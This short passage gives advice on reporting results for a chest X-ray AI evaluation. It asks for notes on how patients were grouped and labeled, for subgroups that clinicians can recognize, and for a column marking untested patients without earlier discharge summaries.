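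The notes under the table should explain how the evaluator assigned patients to groups, who or what labeled the X-rays, and how many patients the X-rays came from. A doctor can't compute a risk score from a language model's embeddings at the bedside, so the published table should also use groups that staff can recognize, such as patients with and without a confirmed earlier effusion. It also needs a column for patients with no earlier discharge summary, where every entry for this study would be "not tested".
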